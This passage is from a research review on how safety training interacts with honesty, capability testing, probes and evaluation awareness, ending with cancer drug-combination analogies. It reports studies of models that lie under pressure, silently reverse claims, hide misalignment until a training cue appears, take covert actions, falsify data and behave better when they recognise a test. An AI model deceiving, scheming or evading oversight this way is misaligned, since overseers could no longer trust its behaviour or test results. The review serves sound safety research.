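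The comparison uses finished models that differ in many ways, and it lacks the most basic arm, the same model without refusal training. It therefore can't show a side effect of refusal training or an interaction with it. The differences within the Grok family are also evidence against the simple claim that refusal training makes models lie, unless xAI trained those models to refuse in very different ways.

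### Truthfulness after preference training

In an earlier study, *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) did compare models before and after training. They trained four small models on about 100,000 comparisons between answers, which Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. The models first imitated the preferred answers and then went through preference optimisation, either with DPO or with an older method that uses a separate model to score answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, accuracy fell by an average of 25%, and most of the fall came from the imitation stage.

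This side effect followed training on helpfulness and harmlessness data together. The study didn't test either kind of data alone, so its results can't show which was responsible. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data caused another side effect, a sharp rise in agreement with stereotyped statements, because such data can teach a model to agree with users. Learning to agree with users might also make a model less truthful.

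A wrong answer on TruthfulQA isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may believe it. A later benchmark, MASK, distinguishes lies from mistakes by asking a neutral question to learn what a model believes, then pressing it to say something else. *AISN 49 Superintelligence Strategy*, a newsletter issue about the benchmark, reports that 30 models were tested and that leading models lied under pressure. Two interventions made models more honest, but neither eliminated lying. All 30 models had already been through their developers' full training, so the test can't isolate the effect of harmlessness training.

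### Reporting what a source says

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without harmlessness data to isolate its effect. They measured honesty narrowly, as whether a model accurately summarises a document it disagrees with. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, identical except for the central claim. One version might report that a large study found a treatment safe, and the other that the study found it dangerous. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate disclaimer.

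Their main measure is the faithfulness gap:

gap = faithful share when the model agrees − faithful share when it disagrees.

If a model accurately summarises 98% of the documents it agrees with and 78% of those it disagrees with, the gap is 20 percentage points.

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B before any safety training and followed the published recipe for Tulu 3, an open family of models. They trained one version on all the data and another without the safety data, then tested each version after the imitation stage and again after DPO.

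| Training | Gap without safety data | Gap with safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 8.7 points | 9.7 points |
| Imitation, then DPO | 20.2 points | 21.8 points |

Safety data widened the gap by only 1.0 point after imitation and 1.6 points after DPO. With 940 pairs, these differences amount to about 9 and 15 documents, which could easily be noise. DPO widened the gap by 11.5 points even without safety data. More than nine-tenths of the final gap remained when the researchers removed the safety data.

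The small totals combine two opposite effects. On subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, removing the safety data improved faithfulness by 2.2 points after imitation and 7.5 points after DPO. On false facts and faulty maths, removing it made the models slightly less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues call safety data a primary driver of the problem on sensitive subjects, and the 7.5-point gain does support a side effect of the data there. The loss of faithfulness may be acceptable, since the same data raised the models' average score on safety tests from 48.4 to 80.1.

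The table's four arms test two interventions, safety data and DPO. Adding their separate effects to the 8.7-point starting gap predicts a gap of 21.2 points with both, close to the observed 21.8, so there is little sign of an interaction overall. On sensitive subjects, the harm from safety data more than tripled after DPO, which looks like synergy. But the models trained with safety data received some at each stage, so the larger total dose could also explain the increase. Separating the two explanations would take another arm, with safety data in the imitation stage and none in DPO.

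The gap also counts some honest behaviour as unfaithful. On sensitive subjects, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents it disagreed with, which is unhelpful but not deceptive. Reversing a claim without saying so is deceptive, because a reader would believe the opposite of what the document says. Sonnet 4.6 did this in only 1.3% of cases, but in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model the rate rose from 6.2% to 46.9% after DPO.

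Silent reversals almost disappeared when the researchers replaced their formal, institutional documents with 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Seven models, each tested with two prompts, produced 2 reversals in 4,592 summaries. Many summaries were still unfaithful, mostly because they softened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "alleges".

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that DPO widens the gap because its training pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the worse answer. They tested this with the Tulu 3 reward model, which scores answers on the same kind of preferences. It still scored the faithful answer higher in 78.6% of pairs on sensitive subjects, compared with 97.4% on matters of opinion. By the covariance rule, a reward that usually favours faithful answers should make a model more faithful, so this reward doesn't by itself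 explain the damage. A second way of pairing the answers gave a conflicting result.

### Harmlessness-trained reward models

Reward models offer some evidence that honesty and harmlessness can go together. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 of them on the Anthropic comparisons that Li and colleagues had used. A third of the models learned only from the helpfulness data, a third only from the harmlessness data and a third from both. The researchers then checked how often each type gave its highest score to the best answer.

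| Test | Guessing | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 25% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% |
| LLMBar, with a misleading alternative | 50% | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |
| AlpacaEval, ordinary answer quality | 50% | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |

The harmlessness-only models did best at picking out factual answers and at rejecting answers that look good but don't follow the instructions. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models harder to fool.

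The last row suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that the harmlessness-only models may simply tend to pick less polished answers. On ordinary pairs, they picked the better answer just 15.9% of the time, far below chance. The same tendency would raise their scores on LLMBar, where the wrong answer is often the more polished one. When the researchers switched off the neurons most active on harmlessness data, scores on AlpacaEval rose by 6 to 18 points and scores on the four adversarial LLMBar tests fell by 7 to 12, as one would expect if this tendency caused both results.

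The factuality result is harder to explain away, but the advantage over the helpfulness-only models is small, at about 5 points. At most, the result suggests that harmlessness data doesn't necessarily teach a reward model to favour falsehoods. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could still become less honest.

The study has no untrained arm. If random guessing is a fair baseline, harmlessness data raised factuality by 7.5 points and helpfulness data by 2.7, so adding the two effects predicts about 35% for training on both. Training on both gave 27.2%, which counts as suppression because it is lower than the result for either kind of data alone, although the differences are small. Dose may be part of the reason, because the full Anthropic dataset contains more helpfulness comparisons than harmlessness ones.

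Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the conflict inside the models. About half of the neurons that mattered most for one aim also mattered for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. In the models trained on both aims, switching off these shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to either aim lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. They also copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-aim models into the models trained on both. On harmlessness tests, activations from the two kinds of single-aim model tended to push results in opposite directions, much like the opposite-effect neurons that Meng and colleagues found in language models. This pattern was very weak on helpfulness tests.

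Evidence from language models is less reliable. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, tuned four models separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. On TruthfulQA, the harmlessness-tuned version of Mistral scored 78.9%, compared with 72.5% for the version labelled as the base model. Gemma and DeepSeek improved by similar amounts. But the paper's text says these base versions had already had some fine-tuning, so there may be no untreated model for comparison. The score is also the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so it can rise without the model becoming more truthful. The Llama results are especially odd, because harmlessness tuning gave a higher honesty score (76.9%) than honesty tuning did (61.5%).

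### Rewarding an honest way out

One remedy is to give the model a better-paid alternative to lying. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-5, using a method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Instead of teaching a model either to comply or to refuse, it rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. For each answer, the reward is

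r = h·s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer has s = 0 and earns nothing. Under this formula a flat refusal also earns little, because it isn't helpful. A refusal that explains itself and suggests a safe alternative can have a high h, so the model can earn a good reward without pretending to comply.

The formula can still reward false answers. If the safety grader mistakes a fake poison recipe for a real one, the recipe gets no reward. But if the safety grader recognises that the recipe can't work and the helpfulness grader doesn't, both give it high scores, and it gets a higher reward than an honest refusal.

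Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two versions of a model that were otherwise trained alike. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. The researchers measured safety and helpfulness but not honesty, so whether safe-completion training prevents strategic dishonesty is still an open question. They also didn't test a version with neither kind of training, which they would need to measure the side effects of either method, or a version with both, which they would need to measure an interaction.

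*ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering for a similar purpose. It keeps the model's refusals but steers their content towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

In OpenAI's work on confessions, also from 2025, a model answers and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader rewards this report only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. This removes the incentive to hide a false recipe afterwards, provided that the grader can tell an honest report from a dishonest one, but the model still has an incentive to write the recipe because it could earn full marks. To find out whether harmlessness training weakens confessions, researchers would have to train a model to confess both with and without harmlessness training.

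Telling a model to be faithful can make it less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues added such an instruction to their prompts for fifteen models. The median improvement was 8.8 points, but five models got worse or failed to improve. Without the instruction, one of these five, a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, often summarised objectionable claims accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction prohibited adding any opinion or judgment, which ruled out these disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on social bias fell by 26.3 points.

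Changing the training data worked better. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the DPO pairs so that the faithful summary of an objectionable document was the preferred answer, then repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Training on the rebuilt pairs is a form of honesty training, so this run and two earlier ones make up three arms of a four-arm test. The earlier runs trained one model with neither the safety data nor the rebuilt pairs (a gap of 20.2 points) and one with the safety data alone. The missing arm is a model with the rebuilt pairs but no safety data. If its gap were much smaller than 10.7 points, that would suggest that harmlessness training weakens the effect of honesty training.

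## Training that hides what tests and probes look for

Safety training can lower the measured rate of a fault by making the fault rarer or by making it harder to detect. If a test raises no false alarms, then

measured rate = true rate × chance of detection.

Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 10% of requests and a test catches 80% of those answers, so the measured rate is 8%. Training then halves the true rate to 5% but also cuts the chance of detection to 20%. The measured rate falls to 1%, which makes it look as if training has removed 87.5% of the dangerous answers.

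The true rate and the detection rate can't be determined from the test result alone. The measured rate would also be 1% if training had cut the true rate to 1.25% and left detection at 80%, or had doubled the true rate to 20% and cut detection to 5%.

Doctors face this problem when a patient takes antibiotics before a blood culture, a test that tries to grow bacteria from a blood sample. The drug may kill bacteria in the patient, but it may also keep the survivors from growing in the laboratory. A negative culture could mean that the infection is gone or that the drug is masking it, so doctors prefer to take the sample before starting antibiotics.

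### Refusals that hide abilities

A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still be able to do so. The refusal improves safety with ordinary users, because they get no help. But developers also need to know what the model could do for someone who got around its refusals or trained them away, and refusals can hide this on a test of ability, where they usually look like wrong answers.

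Four of the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) help assess whether the model could assist a novice in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI reports the original scores alongside scores that count every refusal as a success.

| Test | Threshold for concern | Original score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
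| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Refusals determined the result only on the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people normally gain in a laboratory. The gap between the two scores on this test amounts to 16 questions. If the model had answered those as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 86%, still above the threshold.

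Counting refusals as successes gives an upper limit on a model's capability, but this limit rises whenever the model refuses more, even if it is no more capable. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training. Scores adjusted this way are therefore a poor guide to which model is more capable.

Developers can avoid this guesswork by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which isn't trained to refuse. OpenAI did so for harder biology tests, which assess whether a model could help experts develop new threats. Refusals seem to have hidden little on these tests. On predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, both below the threshold of 0.75. On a test about altered proteins, the helpful-only version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one, at 0.35 compared with 0.40.

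Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals tended to lower the model's performance in expert trials and in automated tests about known weapons. Several of the published scores therefore come from an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic also gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

A helpful-only version can also show that a refusal hid little ability. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version complied, but Anthropic reports that it was well below the level needed to run such an operation by itself. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored high enough to raise concern, but Anthropic calls that result inconclusive because the test now seems too easy and its targets were simulated people.

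Helpful-only versions are imperfect controls. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier point in training, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic also suspects it may have been more prone to some errors of scientific judgment than the final model. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* raises the possibility that training a model to stop refusing works only on the kinds of request in the training data and leaves much of the model's harmlessness training intact elsewhere. If so, a helpful-only version's score may still understate what the model can do.

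### Faults that return with a cue

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, models that learn to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies. One mixes harmless examples into the bad data, another trains the model on harmless examples afterwards, and the third changes the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable or expected.

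All three remedies greatly reduced misalignment on standard questions, often to almost nothing. But misalignment returned when the questions included cues from the training data, a pattern the researchers call conditional misalignment.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

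Other experiments used insecure code, and the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The questions were unrelated to programming. The table compares results with and without cues.

| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | Fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
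| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4.1 | Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Python string | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Teaching materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |

A few harmless examples were enough to nearly eliminate misaligned answers on the standard test. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the cue, but 25.0% of the time with it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gives misaligned answers 20% of the time on standard questions and 65% of the time with coding cues. These figures come from an earlier experiment, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that mixing in harmless data reduced the misalignment by more than half and hid most of what was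 left.

Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better. The remaining 0.41% is about ten answers at most, because the researchers collected 800 answers from each of three trained models. The order of training may explain why this remedy left less misalignment than mixing did, but the amounts of harmless data also differed.

The third remedy includes inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that would explain the bad behaviour. For example, if the instruction tells the model to be evil, writing insecure code follows the instruction, so training on that code puts less pressure on the model to become worse in general. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model.

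Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code by telling it during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, even an instruction to be truthful could trigger misalignment. The same instruction didn't do this to the original model or to one trained on secure code, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the result.

In another experiment, inoculation made the behaviour more common when the test prompt included the inoculation instruction. The training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a prompt asked for that format, models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without that instruction,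 seven of the ten identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Telling the models never to adopt an unexpected character also led them to identify as Hitler in many answers. Fewer prompts triggered the behaviour after training with a different inoculation prompt, so the results depend heavily on the wording.

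Anthropic uses inoculation prompting when it trains Claude, and MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it works better in Anthropic's training partly because the models learn from their own answers and reason before answering. They tested both ideas by training models on false answers to trivia questions, using the inoculation prompt as the cue. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's.

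The evidence on reasoning is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when it trained on answers that included another model's reasoning. It fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the text of the reasoning.

The harm from a conditional fault depends on how often people supply the cue. If 5% of users' requests asked for a Python string, the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code might misbehave in about 1.1% of all requests because of those requests alone. A developer who doesn't know about the bad training data is unlikely to guess the cue. Testing the model in more kinds of situations helps only if some of them resemble the training. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, safety training on chats removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained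 on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

The way a test scores answers can also hide misalignment that remains after training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and counts scores below a cut-off as misaligned. Consistency training lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 6.7 percentage points with a cut-off of 40, but by only 1.6 with a cut-off of 20. Most of the improvement therefore came from borderline answers. Severely misaligned answers may have been rarer to begin with, so the smaller drop doesn't by itself show that they were harder to remove.

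### Models that recognise a test

A conditionally misaligned model can pass a test without recognising it, because the test lacks the cue that triggers the misaligned behaviour. A model with evaluation awareness may instead behave well because it recognises the test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the two cases look the same within a test, although only the second is strategic.

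Evaluation awareness makes it hard to judge training against scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a developer didn't intend. Such training may remove the goals or teach the model to hide them better, and the bad behaviour disappears from tests either way. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes an experiment with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The researchers taught the models to read and apply written rules against deception before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information.

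| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Stated awareness before | Stated awareness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training made covert actions about 30 times rarer, but the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and less common when they added such remarks. Awareness of being tested therefore reduced covert actions, and could explain part of the improvement.

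Stated awareness of being tested can't explain most of the drop in o3's covert actions, though. After training, 4.5% of o3's attempts included a remark about being tested. Even if all of those attempts would otherwise have ended in a covert action, the covert action rate would have been at most 4.9%, compared with 13% before training. The same calculation gives at most 5.8% for o4-mini, compared with 8.7% before training. These limits account only for stated awareness, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

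The increase in awareness may not be specific to anti-scheming training. In a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve abilities, stated awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Measuring how much awareness the anti-scheming training added would require a control arm with a similar amount of unrelated training.

OpenAI also tested the training on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception fell by 55%, from 31.4% to 14.2%, while o3's covert actions fell by 97% in the artificial tests. OpenAI measured deception differently in the ChatGPT-like conversations and warns against comparing the figures directly. Evaluation awareness would produce such a gap if the models recognised the artificial tests more easily, but the rules may also have worked less well on ordinary conversations.

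Most of o4-mini's improvement from anti-scheming training survived further training. When the researchers then trained it on other abilities, such as programming, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. The later training reversed about 6% of the original gain, by the regression rate that Meng and colleagues use for successive defences. Apollo Research advises developers to check for interactions between anti-scheming training and the rest of their training. This result alone can't establish an interaction, because the experiment had no arm with only the further training.

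By 2026, models were mentioning tests much more often. Apollo Research also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI's system card reports that the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% or 50.6% of attempts, depending on how long it could reason. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model showed evaluation awareness so often and testing time was short.

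OpenAI tried to separate test awareness from improvement by comparing the two models on 54,218 past programming tasks from its staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned a test. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the difference, but Astra could still have recognized tests without mentioning them and behaved better as a result.

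Researchers have several ways to look for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't mention. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts unprompted remarks about being tested, and also asks the model after a task whether the task was a test. A model that answers correctly can recognise tests, though it may not have considered whether it was being tested during the task.

Another approach reads the model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told a model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. In all six models, the probe distinguished real conversations from test questions better than chance in at least one layer. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe's readings also correlated only weakly with whether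 an answer mentioned a test (below 0.19 in every layer).

The weak correlation might mean that models often recognise tests without saying so. It might also mean that the probe detects something else, since real conversations differ from test questions in subject and style. But steering three of the models along the probe's direction made them mention tests more often, so the direction has some connection with awareness. Either way, counting remarks about testing is a poor way to measure what a model has recognised.

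Heidari and colleagues also followed two open models, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, through training. Both could distinguish tests from real conversations after pretraining. The distinction became clearer after they were trained to imitate good answers, then changed little during DPO and training to reason. Remarks about testing followed a similar pattern in the smaller model, rising from 0.5% to 3.7% after imitation training. In the larger model, they rose from 0.9% to 3.4% after imitation training and to 6.1% after training to reason. This suggests that ordinary training can increase evaluation awareness even when it doesn't target scheming.

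### Whether refusal training weakens probes

If refusal training changed how a model represents harmful requests, a probe built before the training might stop working. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that the model no longer recognises such requests.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether an old probe still works on a newer model. Tsatsos took four models that had only been through pretraining and trained a probe on each to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two later versions of its model: the developer's chatbot and a version that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

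The probes worked about as well on later versions of the model as on the original. The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The change in AUC from the original model to a later version ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on the main set of requests and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set.

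The probes kept working even though the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°. If rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two groups, where θ is the angle of rotation. For a 30° rotation this is 87%, usually enough to leave most requests in the right order. In the models that had imitated DeepSeek-R1, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, slightly more than expected from rotation alone.

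Part of this stability may come from the wording of the requests, which training doesn't change. On the second set, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A classifier that saw only the text came within 0.03 of the probes' AUC in the closest case. A probe that responds mainly to alarming words could keep working after almost any training, which would reveal little about how the model processes the meaning of a request.

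Probes may also keep working when a model's behaviour gets worse. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that after agents had stopped refusing harmful tasks, a probe still classified their activations, on average, as indicating harm. Panfilov and colleagues found that strategic dishonesty misled monitors that used only a model's answers, but not probes of its activations.

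Other evidence suggests that training can shift the activations a probe relies on. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training a Llama chatbot on only ten harmful examples quickly weakened the activations behind refusal and moved them away from their original directions. A probe fixed to those directions would probably become less accurate. But this training removes refusals instead of teaching them, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusal training.

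The Olmo results point to a similar risk for probes of evaluation awareness. Between pretraining and the imitation stage, the probe's direction rotated by about 44° in the smaller model and 34° in the larger one. Heidari and colleagues built a new probe at each stage, so they could still detect the signal, which had become clearer, but they didn't test whether the original probe would have missed it.

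Training a model directly against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, so *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) refits its probes as the model changes.

There is little evidence on whether ordinary refusal training weakens probes. Tsatsos tested the full training of several chatbots, which covers much more than refusals, and used probes for harmful requests, not for deception or hidden goals. A direct test would train two copies of a model, with and without refusal data, and apply both an old probe and a newly fitted one to each. If only the old probe failed on the copy with refusal data, refusal training would have moved the signal. If the new probe failed too, the training would have removed the signal or changed it into a form that a simple probe can't read.

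## Combinations that help, with and without synergy

Two interventions can be worth combining even if neither strengthens the other. Suppose drug A works for 30 patients out of 100, drug B works for a different 30, and doctors can't tell in advance who will respond to which. Giving everyone both drugs helps 60 patients instead of 30. No patient does better on both drugs than on the better drug alone, so there is no synergy within any patient. Bliss independence applied to the whole group would still suggest synergy, because it predicts only 51 responses. Safety techniques can complement each other in the same way if they fail on different requests.

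### Different patients, different drugs

Differences between patients seem to explain much of the success of many cancer drug combinations. Palmer and Sorger (2017), in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*, tested this by assuming independent action, which means that each patient responds to a pair of drugs exactly as well as to whichever drug works better for them alone. This applies the highest single agent rule to each patient instead of to the group's average.

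One of Palmer and Sorger's examples is a trial of two melanoma drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Tumours shrank by at least 30% in 24% of patients on ipilimumab and 54% on nivolumab. Median progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, was about 3 months on ipilimumab, 7 months on nivolumab and 13 months on both. To see whether independent action could explain the 13 months, Palmer and Sorger simulated patients by drawing a time for each drug from the trial's single-drug results and keeping the longer of the two. The predicted median was 14 months if a patient's responses to the two drugs were unrelated, and about 13 if they were weakly correlated (0.25).

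The benefit shrinks as the correlation between patients' responses to the two drugs rises, and disappears at a correlation of 1, when the same patients do well on both. Trials can't measure this correlation directly, because each patient usually receives only one treatment. Palmer and Sorger estimated it from experiments on mice carrying pieces of tumours from 277 patients, which let researchers test many treatments on the same tumour. The average correlation was 0.37 for all pairs of drugs and 0.51 for drugs with related targets. Of 41 stomach tumours, 27% went at least three months without progressing on one drug and 17% did so on another. Hardly any did so on both, so if the two drugs act independently, combining them should keep 41% of tumours from progressing for that long.

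Most of the approved combinations that Palmer and Sorger checked against human trials did about as well as independent action predicts, but about a third did better. In pancreatic cancer, for example, the median time to progression was no more than 2 months with either 5-fluorouracil or oxaliplatin alone. Independent action predicts a median of about 2 months for the pair, but the observed median was 4.2 months.

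The predictions for human trials rely on a correlation measured mostly in mice. If patients' responses to two drugs are strongly correlated, independent action predicts a smaller benefit, and some interaction would be needed to explain the results. The analysis also can't follow the 10–40% of patients whose cancer had not progressed when a trial ended. Two strong responses may have reinforced each other in those patients.

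Variation between patients can outweigh antagonism. In Palmer and Sorger's simulations, combining two drugs with unrelated responses helped the group as much as tripling the dose of one drug. A pair could therefore be antagonistic in every patient, as if each drug's dose had fallen by a third, and still help the group more than giving everyone the same single drug. Each patient might do better on the right drug alone at full dose, but doctors often don't know which drug that is.

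Combining drugs at random rarely brings this benefit. In the mouse data, fewer than 5% of all possible pairs were likely to beat the best single drug for the tumour type.

### Adding up the months

Independent action assumes that the weaker drug adds nothing for a given patient. Hwangbo, Patterson and colleagues (2023), in *Additivity predicts the efficacy of most approved combination therapies for advanced cancer*, tested a more generous rule, which adds the time that each drug gains:

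PFS_AB = PFS_A + PFS_B − PFS_untreated,

where PFS is progression-free survival. Doctors detect progression only at scheduled scans, so even a patient on a useless drug appears to go a month or two without it. The subtraction avoids counting that time twice. If a patient would go 8 months on A, 5 months on B and 2 months untreated, the rule predicts 11 months on both. Independent action predicts 8.

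Hwangbo and colleagues applied both rules to 37 combinations that US regulators had approved for advanced cancer between 1995 and 2020, using data from 24,723 patients.

| Result of the combination | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better than adding the gains predicts | 2 | 5% |
| Consistent with adding the gains | 25 | 68% |
| Worse than that, but consistent with independent action | 9 | 24% |
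| Worse than independent action predicts | 1 | 3% |

On average, independent action improved progression-free survival by 7%, the weaker drug's contribution added another 4%, and any synergy added at most 2%.

The 25 combinations (68%) counted as additive may not all be exactly additive, because some trials were too small to detect a departure from additivity and ten of the 25 combinations were also consistent with independent action. With 37 comparisons and a 5% significance threshold, about one combination would look synergistic by chance. Of the two synergies found, the evidence is stronger for a three-drug treatment for multiple myeloma (p = 0.0001) than for palbociclib with letrozole in breast cancer (p = 0.023). A randomised trial later compared the palbociclib-letrozole combination with palbociclib and fulvestrant, which is additive, and detected no difference in progression-free survival.

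Approved combinations are unusually successful, so Hwangbo and colleagues also looked at 36 trials published between 2014 and 2018, whatever their results. The additive rule correctly predicted all 27 successes and seven of the nine failures. Without knowing of any interaction, a developer can therefore often tell whether a combination will succeed from how well each drug works alone.

Schlachter, Miller and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to five large trials in urinary tract cancer in *Additivity, Not Synergy, Underlies the Efficacy of Current Combination Regimens*. None of the combinations was synergistic; three were additive and two less than additive. The additive ones include enfortumab vedotin with pembrolizumab, which cut the risk of death by 53% compared with chemotherapy, and durvalumab with tremelimumab, which did no better than chemotherapy because the drugs added too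 little to each other.

Both trials with less-than-additive results paired an immune drug with chemotherapy based on either cisplatin or carboplatin. The results were additive with cisplatin but significantly less than additive with carboplatin. Schlachter and colleagues conclude that carboplatin weakens the immune drugs. But doctors chose between cisplatin and carboplatin for each patient, so the two groups may also have differed in how well they responded to the immune drugs.

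Palmer is an author of all three of these studies, and other analyses find somewhat more evidence of interaction. *Developing combination strategies using PD-1 checkpoint inhibitors to treat cancer* reports that one class of immune drug exceeded Bliss independence when combined with chemotherapy or with drugs that block blood vessel growth. It found no such excess in combinations of two immune drugs. *Evaluating synergistic versus additive effects of the triplet regimen* found that patients with prostate cancer lived longer on three drugs than independent action predicts (p = 0.046). That could be ordinary additivity rather than synergy. The comparison also drew on two trials with different patients, since the cancer had already spread at diagnosis in 86.1% of patients in one trial and 72.5% in the other.

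### Safety techniques that fail together

A patient on two drugs can benefit if either one works, and a developer who combines several safety techniques may avoid harm if any one of them works. Engineers call this defence in depth. They often picture each safeguard as a slice of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only when the holes in all the slices line up.

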